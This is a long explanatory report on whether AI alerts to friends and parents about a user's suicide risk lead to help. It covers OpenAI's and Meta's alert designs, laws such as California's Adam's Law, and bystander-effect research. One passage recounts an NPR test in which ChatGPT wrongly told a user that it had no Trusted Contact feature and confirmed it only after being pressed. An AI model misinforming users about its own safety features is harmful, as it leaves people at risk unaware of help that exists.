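# When AI systems alert ordinary people to someone at risk: whether the alerts lead to help, and what makes them work

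## The steps from an AI system's alert to effective help

Some AI systems now look for signs of suicide risk in what a person writes and notify someone the person knows, who usually has no clinical training. OpenAI's ChatGPT has done this for adults since May 2026. A user names one friend, relative or caregiver as a "trusted contact". If OpenAI's software and then its staff judge that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that signals serious danger, the contact gets a text message, an email or a notification in the app. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the message says only that the user mentioned self-harm in a way that may be cause for worry, and suggests getting in touch. It links to advice on difficult conversations but includes nothing the user wrote, so the contact does not learn how serious the problem is or when it began.

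A handoff is the whole process of passing a detected risk from an AI system to a person expected to act on it. The alert is the message, the recipient is the person who gets it, and the person at risk is the one whose words or behaviour triggered it. Suicide-prevention researchers use the word gatekeeper for a non-specialist, such as a teacher or a priest, who can notice that someone is at risk, ask about it and connect the person to help. The recipient of an alert has much the same job, except that software has already detected the risk.

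Nobody appears to have published data on what happens to people after a chatbot alerts someone about them. An alert leads to effective help only if every step in between succeeds. Researchers have studied most of these steps, though often in other settings.

### What has to go right

The friend can receive an alert only if the user signed up beforehand and the friend accepted the invitation within a week. A reporter for the US public radio network NPR used ChatGPT but had never seen a notice about the feature, and neither had her editor or several other users (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026). A colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it either. OpenAI told NPR that the chatbot may suggest the feature to someone who is typing about suicidal thoughts. The company described adoption as good but gave no numbers.

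The software then has to pick out the right conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it has to flag some harmless conversations to catch a useful share of the dangerous ones. An alert about someone who is not at risk is a false alarm, and precision is the share of alerts that concern someone who is at risk. Human review, in which staff check an alert before it goes out, can remove some false alarms, but it takes time (OpenAI aims for under an hour) and staff may dismiss a real case. Alerts can also fail to reach anyone. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered a report of such a failure in the version for teenagers.

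After the alert arrives, what happens next depends on the recipient, who may be asleep, at work or in the habit of ignoring texts from companies. Recipients who read the alert must understand that it is about possible suicide and feel that it is up to them to act. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* asks recipients to check in, listen and help the person find more support, and assures them that they are not counsellors and are not responsible for the person's safety. This assurance spares recipients a duty that few could carry, but it could also make it easier for them to assume that someone else is handling the matter.

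The same guidance offers opening lines, advises asking directly about suicide, and warns against minimising the person's feelings or using guilt. If the person does not answer, it suggests trying another way to reach them or contacting another trusted person, and calling emergency services if the danger seems immediate. The recipient still has to act on this advice, perhaps with someone who denies that anything is wrong. If the conversation goes well, further help also has to be available, such as a crisis line that answers or a therapist with an open appointment.

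### A worked example

Every figure in this example is invented. It follows 1,000 people at serious risk who use a chatbot with an alert feature.

| Step | Invented success rate | People still in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| The person has enrolled | 20% | 200 |
| The software flags the conversation | 70% | 140 |
| Staff confirm the risk | 90% | 126 |
| The recipient reads the alert in time | 80% | about 101 |
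| The recipient acts | 60% | about 60 |
| The action is helpful | 50% | about 30 |

About 30 people in 1,000 get useful help through the alert, although every step after enrolment succeeds at least half the time. Doubling enrolment to 40% doubles the result to about 60. Raising the last step from 50% to 75%, perhaps by preparing recipients better, brings it to about 45. Because the rates multiply, a given proportional improvement has the same effect at any step, but a step that already works well has little room to improve. Flawless human review would raise the total only to about 34, while universal enrolment would raise it to about 150.

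The multiplication is right only if newcomers resemble the people already enrolled, and they may not. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, told NPR that people who have never opened up about suicidal thoughts may be more reluctant to name a contact when a chatbot suggests it. Those who do enrol probably have closer friends, some of whom would have noticed the trouble without an alert. So some of the 30 would have got help anyway, and doubling enrolment might add fewer than 30 more.

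The table also leaves out whether the person reaches further care. If only 70% of the 30 people who get a helpful response could also get further care, that would be about 21 people. Follow-through, the share of alerts after which the person at risk is connected to help, would then be 21 out of 126, or about 17%, and lower if false alarms were counted. Another 30 people hear from a recipient whose response does not help, and a clumsy response could make things worse for some of them.

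### Who receives the alert

The rates in such a chain depend heavily on who receives the alert. A contact whom the person chose has agreed to the role and has the person's trust, but may live in another city. A parent is usually in the same house and can arrange care for a minor, but the teenager may not have chosen that parent as a confidant, and the parent may be part of the trouble. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) reports "encouraging engagement" from families. Instagram also alerts parents.

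Software that monitors students' school accounts sends alerts to school staff, who have colleagues, procedures and often an on-site counsellor to turn to, at least during school hours. In emergency medicine, alerts usually go to strangers nearby, through phone apps that summon volunteers to a cardiac arrest. Their advantage is speed, which matters most when the task is physical and the same for every patient.

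In China's Tree Hole Action, one of the few schemes with published counts, the alerts go to volunteers. The scheme began with the microblog of a young woman who died by suicide in 2012, where other users left more than two million comments, many about wanting to die. *A Suicide Monitoring and Crisis Intervention Strategy Based on Knowledge Graph Technology* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that reads new comments around the clock and grades each from 0 to 10 by how definite the plan is and how soon the person might act. Comments graded 6 or higher go to a group chat of volunteers, with the writer's age, sex, city and a link to the account. Volunteers then message the person privately. At grade 8 or above, they also try to find and warn the person's family and friends.

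Between July 2018 and December 2020 the volunteers messaged 11,716 people, and 5,283 of them (45%) never replied. This figure measures one step between alert and help, which is whether people respond to an unsolicited message from a stranger. Yang and colleagues also credited the scheme with preventing 3,629 potential suicides. That number is based on the volunteers' own reports, with no comparison group, and in more than half of the cases (1,969) a volunteer judged that several rounds of messages had eased the person's suicidal mood. The volunteers were also not quite lay people, since about a third of the 389 were psychiatric experts, psychologists or trained counsellors, and all had to pass assessments after a course that included 20 sessions of an hour or more.

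### Why friends and parents, and why not professionals

The simplest reason to involve ordinary people is the number of cases. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied that rate to 900 million weekly users to get about 1.35 million people a week. The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, the US national crisis service, now takes more than 600,000 calls, texts and chats a month, and often around 700,000 or more, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). In a 2025 survey of its call centres, about three in four reported staff shortages. The two totals are not directly comparable, because ChatGPT's users are spread across the world and the same person may be counted in many weeks. Even so, crisis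 lines this short of staff could hardly take on everyone the software flags.

Friends and relatives are also the people many confide in. In *Factors associated with suicidal ideation disclosure*, a French survey, 4,156 respondents had had suicidal thoughts at some point in their lives. Of these, 20% had told only friends or family, 6.3% only health professionals, and another 20% both. Half had told no one. The difference between telling friends or family and telling professionals was much smaller in *Suicidal ideation disclosure* (2019), a survey of 1,616 Australian adults with suicidal thoughts in the past year, where 47% had told someone in their own circle and 42% a health professional. *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours* (2023), a meta-analysis of 94 studies, puts the share who tell anyone at 45.9%. An alert could add most for people who tell no one, but they are probably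 also the least inclined to name a contact.

A friend also generally knows the person's address, whereas 988 counsellors cannot see exactly where a caller is (CBS News, *Will 988 call the police?*). In *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, Drapeau (2024) analysed records from 988 centres and found that emergency services set out but could not find the person in 8.4% of calls from people at imminent risk.

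Some people, and at least one AI company, have been wary of involving the police. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults that Drapeau cites, 41% worried that using 988 would bring law enforcement to them, though CBS News put the figure from the same survey at about one in five. Either figure is high given that about 2% of calls lead to the dispatch of any emergency service, and about 1% to one that the caller did not agree to. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement because the conversations are so private.

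Sending the alert to a friend does not reliably prevent police involvement, however. Drapeau summarises a study of crisis-line calls from people worried about someone else. When that person was at imminent risk, the caller or the counsellor contacted emergency services in 58.1% of cases. The figure was about 44% in an earlier study of imminent-risk calls that did not single out worried third parties. The studies were years apart and the callers differed, but a frightened friend with little information may well be quicker to call emergency services than a counsellor who is talking to the person directly.

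The argument for professionals is mainly about skill. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a human trained in assessing suicide risk who can get the person into care. She would like such a person to be able to join the chat. She added that a contact who turns down the invitation could add to the user's distress. The Australian respondents rated the responses of psychologists and counsellors as the most helpful they had received, and those of parents and hospital staff as the least helpful. This supports involving psychologists and counsellors, but gives little support to making the emergency department the default. KFF cites a study in which suicides among Americans aged 15 to 34 were about 11% below the level expected had 988 not launched. Other services expanded over the same years, and KFF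 says only that 988 may have contributed.

Even when people at risk have a therapist, the therapist may not know how much danger they are in. NPR reported on Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in 2025 at the age of 29. She had a therapist, a close friend, and a father who studies depression, and none of them knew how serious her condition was. She had told ChatGPT, which at that time had no way to notify anyone. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support, and 71.3% were already in therapy or on psychiatric medication. The most common reason for turning to AI, which 62.4% gave, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. Only 40.1% reported having no one they trusted to talk to. Many in this group therefore have someone suitable to alert,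 but the alert would go to the person they were trying not to worry.

One result from that survey suggests that turning to a friend need not replace professional help. Respondents who said a chatbot had suggested a friend, relative or peer had twice the odds of contacting a trusted person afterwards. Those suggestions were also more strongly linked to contacting a professional than suggestions of professional help were. The latter had no detectable link. A single survey cannot establish that the suggestions caused the contacts, and Varadarajan and colleagues asked about advice to the user, not about alerts to someone else. Still, the result makes it plausible that a friend helps most by getting the person to a counsellor.

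### Direct and borrowed evidence

Direct evidence about AI alerts comes from companies' descriptions of their products, journalists' tests, surveys of users, individual cases, and records kept by schools and by volunteer groups such as Tree Hole Action. It is good evidence of what an alert contains and whether people want one, but poor evidence of whether alerts make anyone safer, because almost none of it compares people whose contacts got an alert with similar people whose contacts did not.

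The stronger studies come from other settings, and each is relevant to a different step between the alert and effective help. Experiments on bystanders test when people feel responsible for someone else's emergency, but their subjects mostly see or hear the emergency directly, often among strangers. A friend who gets a text alert is alone and has only a vague sentence about someone they know well. Trials of gatekeeper training measure whether a short course makes people more willing to ask about suicide and better at asking. Those courses usually involve hours of preparation, while a trusted contact may have had none beyond a web page.

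In emergency medicine, some randomised trials have tested sending volunteers trained in resuscitation to nearby cardiac arrests, and others have compared ways of coaching bystanders by phone, with survival among the outcomes. Because cardiac arrest is visible and the correct response hardly varies between patients, these trials are more useful for learning how to get a helper to the scene than what the helper should say on arrival. Research on storm and other public warnings shows how wording and repeated false alarms change what people do. But most of those warnings are meant to get people to protect themselves, whereas someone alerted about a friend is being asked to have a conversation that many people dread.

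## What current systems tell friends and parents

OpenAI and Meta, which owns Instagram, have introduced at least four kinds of alert. The first was ChatGPT's notifications for parents, which arrived in September 2025 with OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025). In February 2026, Meta announced alerts about what teenagers search for on Instagram. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature for adults followed in May. According to Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026), the search alerts became available worldwide on 13 August to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools.

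Meta has also launched the alerts it promised about teenagers' conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. The rollout began on 16 July, according to *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (Najib and Dunn, 2026). Meta started with the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, and promised to reach the rest of the world by the end of the year (Meta, 2026). Other makers of chatbots, phones and parental-control apps may also send alerts.

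The table compares the four designs as the companies describe them. For ChatGPT, it draws mainly on two current OpenAI help pages, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* and *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*. "None described" means that the company's announcements and help pages mention no such step, though one may exist.

| | ChatGPT: parents | ChatGPT: Trusted Contact | Instagram searches | Meta AI chats |
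|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who agrees | Parent and teenager, by linking accounts | Adult user and one adult contact, who has a week to accept | Families using Instagram supervision | Families using Instagram supervision |
| Trigger | Serious self-harm concern, signs of disordered eating, or an account closed over violence | Talk of suicide that signals a serious safety concern | A few searches for suicide or self-harm terms in a short time | A chat suggesting risk of suicide or self-harm, including ambiguous ones |
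| Warning to the person at risk | None described | Yes, before staff review the chat | General notice before the feature started | None described |
| Human review | Trained reviewers, though the process may differ for closed accounts | Trained reviewers | None described | Manual review of every flagged chat |
| Speed | No target given | Review in under an hour, as a goal | No target given | No target given |
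| Content | Type of concern, no chat text | That suicide came up in a worrying way, no chat text | That the teenager repeatedly searched for such terms | That the teenager may be at risk; wording not published |
| Guidance | Support resources, when available | Brief advice and a link to more | Optional expert resources | Expert resources |
| If the recipient does nothing | None described | None described | None described | None described |
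| Emergency services | Parent should call if danger is immediate | Contact should call if danger is immediate | Meta contacts them when it learns of imminent risk | Meta was building a way to contact them in July 2026 |

### Who has to agree

A parent gets notifications from ChatGPT only after linking accounts with the teenager. Either can send the invitation, and either can end the link at any time. If the teenager ends it, OpenAI tells the parent, but the alerts stop. A teenager can link to only one parent at a time, so the other parent depends on the first to pass on any alerts.

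Linking a parent's and a teenager's accounts is separate from the protections that OpenAI applies to all teenagers. O'Leary (2026) wrote in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* that OpenAI automatically moves users to a version of ChatGPT with stricter safeguards if its software estimates that they are under 18. Their parents get alerts only if the family has linked accounts. When OpenAI identifies a linked user as 18 or older, the link ends and the alerts stop. Trusted Contact does not start automatically, so the user has to set it up and find a contact who accepts.

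Correcting a contact's details can switch Trusted Contact off. According to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*, the user has to remove the contact and add them again, and the contact then has another week to accept a new invitation. The feature is also unavailable on accounts that employers and universities provide through ChatGPT's business and education versions. A student who confides in ChatGPT through a university account is therefore not covered, even if they have named a contact on a personal account.

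OpenAI recommends that users talk with the contact before sending the invitation, and offers sample sentences. In one, the user says that a phone call would feel best and asks what would work for the other person. This conversation may be the best preparation a contact gets, because the two can agree on a plan while nobody is in crisis. But the samples describe the future alert as a message that the user "might be having a hard time", and none mentions suicide. A friend who agreed after hearing only that description could be badly shaken by the real alert, unless the invitation had made clear that it would be about suicide.

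### Triggers and human review

Instagram's search alerts have the crudest trigger of the four. Phrases suggesting that a teenager wants to harm themselves count towards an alert, but so do the single words "suicide" and "self-harm", which a student might type for a school assignment or out of worry about a friend. Meta has not said how many searches trigger an alert or within what period. Instagram blocks these searches and shows helplines instead of results, so a teenager may try other words and reach the threshold within minutes. Meta wrote that needless alerts would make the feature less useful overall, but that it had chosen to err on the side of caution.

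Conversations give both software and reviewers more information than search terms do. Meta built a separate AI system to find chats in which a teenager clearly refers to self-harm, even in subtle language. People then check every chat that the system flags. Meta said it does this while it improves its detection, so the check may not be permanent. OpenAI promised, without a similar qualification, that trained staff would review every Trusted Contact notification.

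Human review does not guarantee high precision, because the companies say they prefer a false alarm to a missed case. Meta alerts the parent when a teenager's intent is ambiguous, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it is "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent. Reviewers who follow such a policy can stop obvious mistakes, such as an alert triggered by a chat about the plot of a novel, but they will still alert parents to many doubtful cases. That may be the right choice for a single family, but across millions of users, many parents will have a frightening conversation with a teenager who was in no danger.

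At launch, OpenAI's notifications to parents covered self-harm and "signs of acute distress". They now also cover behaviour that may point to disordered eating, and the closing of an account over conversations about violence. Parents can no longer assume that a notification is about suicide, so they have to rely on its brief description of the concern. OpenAI warns parents that the notifications are not real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns.

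Unlike the other three, Trusted Contact warns the person at risk first. Before anyone at OpenAI looks at the conversation, ChatGPT shows the user a message that the company may notify their contact, with suggestions for reaching that person directly. According to OpenAI, a conversation without this warning does not go to reviewers and cannot lead to an alert. The warning lets the user talk to the contact first and explain things in their own words. It also lets a user who regrets saying so much remove the contact, but OpenAI's help pages do not make clear whether this would stop an alert already under review.

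### What the recipient reads

OpenAI has published a sample of the message that a trusted contact receives. The message is under 150 words long. It names the user, says that "they discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern", and explains that the recipient is getting the message as the user's trusted contact and can reach out. It encourages small actions, such as expressing care, and assures recipients that they are "not responsible for keeping them safe". It ends by cautioning that the software can misread conversations and advising recipients to call emergency services or a helpline if immediate safety is a concern.

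One strength of the sample is that it uses the word "suicide", whereas OpenAI's launch announcement in May described a message about self-harm, a term that also covers injury without any wish to die. Another is that the recipient knows at once who is at risk and why they got the message.

OpenAI's message to the trusted contact is weaker on what to do next. Its only indication of time is that OpenAI "recently" detected the conversation, and it does not suggest when to contact the person. The advice to ask directly about suicide is available only through a link, so a recipient who does not follow it will miss that advice. The message also describes the recipient as part of a "broader support network", but OpenAI alerts no other friends or relatives, so the others in that network will not know unless the recipient tells them.

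OpenAI's longer guide is better. In it, OpenAI suggests finding a private moment, offers four ways to ask about suicidal thoughts, and reassures the recipient that research has found asking does not make them worse. If the person says yes, OpenAI advises asking whether they are thinking of acting today or soon, and what would help them feel safe. It then suggests calling or texting a crisis line together, and ending by setting a specific time for the next check-in.

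Some of the advice would be hard to follow. OpenAI suggests keeping the conversation general at first, with openers such as "You have not seemed like yourself lately." A recipient in another city may not have noticed any change, and the person at risk already knows that an alert may have gone out. Pretending to call by chance could make that person trust the recipient less. The guide has no sample sentence for telling the person that ChatGPT sent a worrying message.

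The advice on danger is also rather blunt. The guide tells recipients to contact emergency services if the person has a plan to harm themselves, without distinguishing a plan for tonight from a vague plan for later. A friend who followed this exactly would call an ambulance, or in some places the police, for people whom a crisis counsellor might have helped by phone. The guide mentions helplines as a source of advice for the recipient, which is probably its most useful line for an unsure friend. It leaves out the common suicide-prevention advice to help put anything dangerous out of reach.

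Parents get less guidance. On its parental-controls help page, OpenAI tells them to ask about immediate safety, listen without judgement, and help the teenager contact a trusted person, a professional or a helpline. The page offers no sample questions and does not mention asking directly about suicide. OpenAI's support staff will not provide the transcript, so the parent has to learn from the teenager what happened. Meta includes what it calls expert resources with both of its alerts, but its announcements do not reproduce them. On Instagram, parents see the resources only if they choose to open them.

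### When nobody responds

OpenAI and Meta describe in detail how they send an alert but say almost nothing about what happens if the recipient ignores it. Neither mentions a reminder, a request to confirm that the recipient has read the message, or a second recipient. OpenAI does warn users that their contact may not be available right away, that they should not rely on Trusted Contact alone, and that it "is not an emergency service".

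In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was working out when to contact law enforcement or other emergency services itself, for example if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent. The current help page for parents contains no such procedure and leaves contacting emergency services to the parent, just as the Trusted Contact guidance leaves it to the friend.

Meta is closer to having a second route to help, one that does not depend on a parent reading a message. It already contacts emergency services when it becomes aware of a Facebook or Instagram post that suggests a credible risk of suicide. In July 2026 it was building the ability to do the same for conversations that adults and teenagers have with Meta AI. These calls could lead to police arriving at the person's home.

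### NPR's test and the experts' views

Most of these details matter only to people who know that the feature exists. The NPR reporter who had never seen a notice about Trusted Contact asked ChatGPT about it with help from a producer, Megan Lim, who had just opened her first account. Lim asked by voice whether ChatGPT had a Trusted Contact feature for people with mental health issues. It replied that it could see no such general feature and that she might be thinking of another app. ChatGPT confirmed that the feature existed and that users could find it in the settings only after the reporter insisted.

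OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact does not yet work in voice mode and that it was working on this. This limitation may explain the first answer, but it also means that people who prefer talking to typing get less protection. OpenAI's help page invites users to ask ChatGPT about their trusted contact, but in NPR's case ChatGPT would have given them the wrong answer. The test shows that people can easily miss the feature, but it involved too few users to show how many do.

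The experts NPR consulted liked the idea more than the way OpenAI offers it. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who heads the suicide-prevention non-profit Now Matters Now, found the set-up simple when she tried it, but thought it would be harder for someone very upset. Earlier in the year, her organisation had held focus groups about chatbots with people from its support groups for those with suicidal thoughts. The participants wanted to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Holly Wilcox, the Johns Hopkins researcher, agreed that OpenAI would ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

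Jennifer Lockman, the Alabama psychologist, was more doubtful about the choice of contact. A trained clinician helps a patient work out who would be good to turn to, and she did not think a chatbot could do the same. Many people who are seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them, and she was not sure software could get them past that belief. Even so, she saw the feature as another chance to connect people with human support.

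The companies' announcements quote more favorable assessments. Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, which worked with OpenAI on its feature, said that identifying a trusted person beforehand can make it easier to reach out. Larry Magid, who heads the online-safety group ConnectSafely, backed Meta's chat alerts, saying that teenagers have a right to privacy but that parents need to know if a child may be at risk. Neither man offered evidence that alerts lead to help, and such evidence could hardly have existed when the features launched.

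### Legal duties to notify

These alerts have mostly been voluntary so far, but California will soon require them. On 10 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who used ChatGPT and died by suicide in 2025. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that chatbot operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. *A Victory for Children*, a summary by the bill's authors published by Senator Steve Padilla's office, describes a narrower trigger, with operators required to notify a parent of a credible threat of imminent self-harm, or when they are aware that the child has already engaged in it. Operators' child-safety duties begin on 1 July 2027, according to the digest of the law published by CalMatters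 (2026).

The law's effect depends on how quickly the operator must act and how it identifies the parent. *SB 1119* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier draft, described a 12-hour limit and a duty that applied only if the child's account was connected to a parent's. Twelve hours is a long time if the danger is imminent, and OpenAI already aims to review Trusted Contact cases in under one hour. The summaries of the final bill mention neither condition. If the final bill still requires connected accounts, it would do little for teenagers whose parents have never set up the controls.

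OpenAI and Meta already alert parents in less urgent cases than the law seems to require. Meta, for example, includes ambiguous ones. The law may have a larger effect on companion chatbots that have no alerts yet. It could also increase false alarms. According to Senator Steve Padilla's office, families will be able to sue over violations of the duty to notify, and the office's summary mentions no penalty for an unnecessary alert. A company in doubt would then have good reason to send one. OpenAI publicly backed the bill before Newsom signed it. O'Leary left the duty to notify off her list of provisions the company strongly supports, though she noted that OpenAI already offers parents notifications.

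Elsewhere in the US, the usual legal duty is to the user. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with new companion-chatbot laws by the middle of the year. All of these laws require operators to make reasonable efforts to refer users at risk to a crisis service such as 988. Adam's Law goes further, but only for children. It creates no duty to tell anyone about an adult, so Trusted Contact remains optional for both OpenAI and its users.

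### What the companies have published

In their announcements and help pages for these features, OpenAI and Meta do not report how many alerts they have sent, how many were false alarms, or what the recipients did. OpenAI told NPR only that there had been "good adoption". Meta does report making more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services worldwide in 2025, but these followed posts on its platforms and were not alerts to parents. It did not report how often responders found someone in danger or what happened to the person afterwards.

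Some of the missing numbers should be easy to produce. A company that reviews every flagged conversation can count how many its staff dismiss, and it can probably see how many recipients open the guidance. But it would have to ask the recipient or the person at risk some days later to learn whether the two talked and whether it helped. Neither OpenAI nor Meta describes doing this.

Senate Bill 243, a 2025 California law, requires operators of companion chatbots to report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027, and the office will post data from the reports online. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the reports must include the number of crisis referrals. That number will measure how often chatbots pointed users to a crisis service, not how often friends or parents received alerts or acted on them.

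Adam's Law adds independent audits of how well operators protect children, and these could cover the duty to notify parents. The earlier draft would have required the state's attorney general to publish a yearly report on the audits and give researchers access to anonymised audit data. The digest of the final law mentions neither requirement, and any audit report the attorney general obtains will be confidential.

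## Bystander research: when people act in someone else's emergency

Someone who receives an alert is much like a witness to an accident, in that another person may be in danger and help may depend on what they do. Psychologists began to study how witnesses respond to emergencies after Kitty Genovese was murdered in New York in 1964. The New York Times reported that 38 neighbours had watched the attack and none had called the police. Later researchers questioned this account, and one neighbour apparently shouted at the attacker to leave her alone. But the story led the social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley to investigate why people who care about a victim might still do nothing.

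### The five steps to helping

Latané and Darley proposed that helping in an emergency takes five steps. The bystander has to notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, take responsibility for doing something, work out how to help, and then do it. According to EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology*, they doubted that bystanders would manage this because emergencies usually come quickly and without warning, and most people are unprepared for them.

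An alert gets people to notice a possible emergency, at least if they read it. OpenAI's sample message to trusted contacts also makes the danger much clearer by using the word "suicide", but it says the alert may be mistaken, so the recipient still has to judge whether this is an emergency. The message gives mixed signals about responsibility, because it singles out one person and then tells them that the user's safety is not their responsibility. It gives the recipient only a little help in deciding what to do, and starting the conversation is entirely up to them.

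The presence of other people can interfere with several of these steps, making each witness less likely to help. This is called the bystander effect. A witness who knows that others are watching may feel less responsible, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. A witness who sees others doing nothing may take their calm as a sign of safety, although they may be just as unsure and taking their cue from the witness. Some witnesses also hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish if they overreact.

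### A seizure and a room full of smoke

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) isolated diffusion of responsibility by keeping witnesses apart. Each of 72 New York University students sat alone in a room and took turns talking about college life over an intercom. The other voices were all recordings. One of them mentioned being prone to seizures and, on his next turn, seemed to have one, choking and begging for help until the sound cut off after about two minutes. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the students could not find out whether anyone else was responding.

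Of the students who thought nobody else could hear the seizure, 85% left the room to report it before the sound cut off. That fell to 62% among those who believed one other person was listening and 31% among those who believed four were. Everyone in the first group eventually reported it, but only 62% of the last group did. Those two groups were small, with 13 students each.

The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané had the impression that these students were still deciding whether to help. Of 65 students who later looked through a list of thoughts they might have had, 26 ticked that they had not known exactly what was happening, 20 that they had thought it must be some sort of fake, and 18 that they had not known what to do. Someone who gets an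 unexpected text message about a friend could easily also be unsure what is happening and what to do, and might take the message for a scam.

*Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* describes another 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, in which the witnesses could see one another. Columbia University students were filling in questionnaires when smoke began to enter the room through a vent. Of those sitting alone, 75% reported it within six minutes. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only 38% of the groups. When the other two people were actors who ignored the smoke, 10% of students reported it. Many who didn't report the smoke thought it was something harmless, such as steam.

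A friend who reads an alert at home, with no calm strangers to look at, will pay close attention to how the person at risk sounds. If that person sounds cheerful on the phone, the friend may conclude that the software was wrong, much as the students concluded that there was no fire.

### The size of the effect and the role of danger

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that people helped less when other bystanders were present, with an average standardised effect of −0.35. A standardised effect is a difference divided by the spread of scores, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. If half of lone witnesses helped, an effect of this size would mean that roughly 35% of accompanied witnesses did.

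The bystander effect was weaker in dangerous situations. In one experiment described in the magazine The Psychologist, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, against 6% of those sitting with someone else. When he was large and brutish, so that the woman was obviously in serious trouble, the figures were 44% and 40%.

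Fischer and colleagues offer two explanations, only one of which applies well to alerts. The first is that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, which upsets them more and makes them readier to act. A clearly worded alert could have some of this effect, though a sentence on a phone is unlikely to upset people as much as the sound of someone choking. The second is that other bystanders offer physical support against an attacker, which is of little use to someone who has to ask a friend about suicide. The bystander effect was also weaker when bystanders were not strangers, and stronger when the others were present only virtually. Both findings apply to two relatives who receive the same alert in different cities.

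Not every study supports the finding about danger. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a review of studies that used camera footage, cites one in which the level of danger did not predict whether bystanders intervened. *A Systematic Review Exploring Variables Related to Bystander Intervention in Sexual Violence* reports that the presence of other people discouraged bystanders in some studies of sexual violence and encouraged them in others.

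### One person's chance and anyone's chance

In real public conflicts, a bystander usually steps in. In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) analysed surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster in England, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9% of these conflicts, at least one bystander tried to calm things down or help a victim. Each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would intervene by about 10%.

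These results may overstate how often bystanders intervene, because Philpot and colleagues counted even a calming gesture as intervention and the footage came mostly from nightlife districts. But the recordings had no sound, so the researchers missed anyone who helped only by speaking. Earlier estimates from police files and observers in bars were lower, ranging from about 11% to 74% of incidents.

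These findings are consistent with the bystander effect, which concerns the chance that a particular person helps, while Philpot and colleagues measured the chance that anyone does. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so most bystanders did nothing even though someone helped in most conflicts. Darley and Latané gave the formula that connects the two probabilities. If each of *n* witnesses independently has a probability *p* of helping, the probability that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

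In the staged seizure, a lone listener had an 85% chance of reporting it before the sound cut off. With two listeners, each had a 62% chance, which would give the victim an 86% chance of help from at least one of them. With five, each had a 31% chance, which would give the victim an 84% chance. The extra listeners almost exactly made up for each person's lower chance of reporting, but help still came later. After 45 seconds, a victim had about a 50% chance of having got help with one listener and no chance with five.

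*Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers* (Stalder, 2008) found that victims may do slightly better with a group than with a lone witness if the group's members know of one another but are apart. After Stalder corrected a small error in a 1981 review co-written by Latané, lone witnesses helped 82% of the time, while at least one member of a separated group would have helped 89% of the time. The group figure is an estimate calculated with a formula, because each of those groups contained only one real person. When witnesses could see or talk to one another, adding more of them did not improve the victim's chances of getting help, and some tests suggested that groups were worse than a single witness.

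Stalder's explanation is that separated witnesses cannot be misled by one another's inaction, so only diffusion of responsibility can hold them back. Several people who each get an alert on their own phone are in the same situation, at least until they start messaging one another.

### Requests to one person or to many

Researchers have also tested the bystander effect online, mostly with small favours instead of emergencies. In a 2000 study by the psychologist Patrick Markey, someone entered 400 chat rooms and asked how to look up a user's profile. Help took longer when more people were in the room, but the delay almost disappeared when the request named someone there. Markey did not assign rooms at random, so busier rooms may have been slower for other reasons.

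The best test of how the number of recipients affects helping is a randomised experiment by Blair, Thompson and Wuensch (2005), in *Electronic Helping Behavior*. They emailed 400 graduate students a request, apparently from a fellow student, for the web address of the university library. Each email appeared to have gone to the recipient alone or to 1, 14 or 49 other people as well.

| Apparent number of recipients | Share who replied |
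|---|---|
| 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 15 | 14% |
| 50 | 14% |

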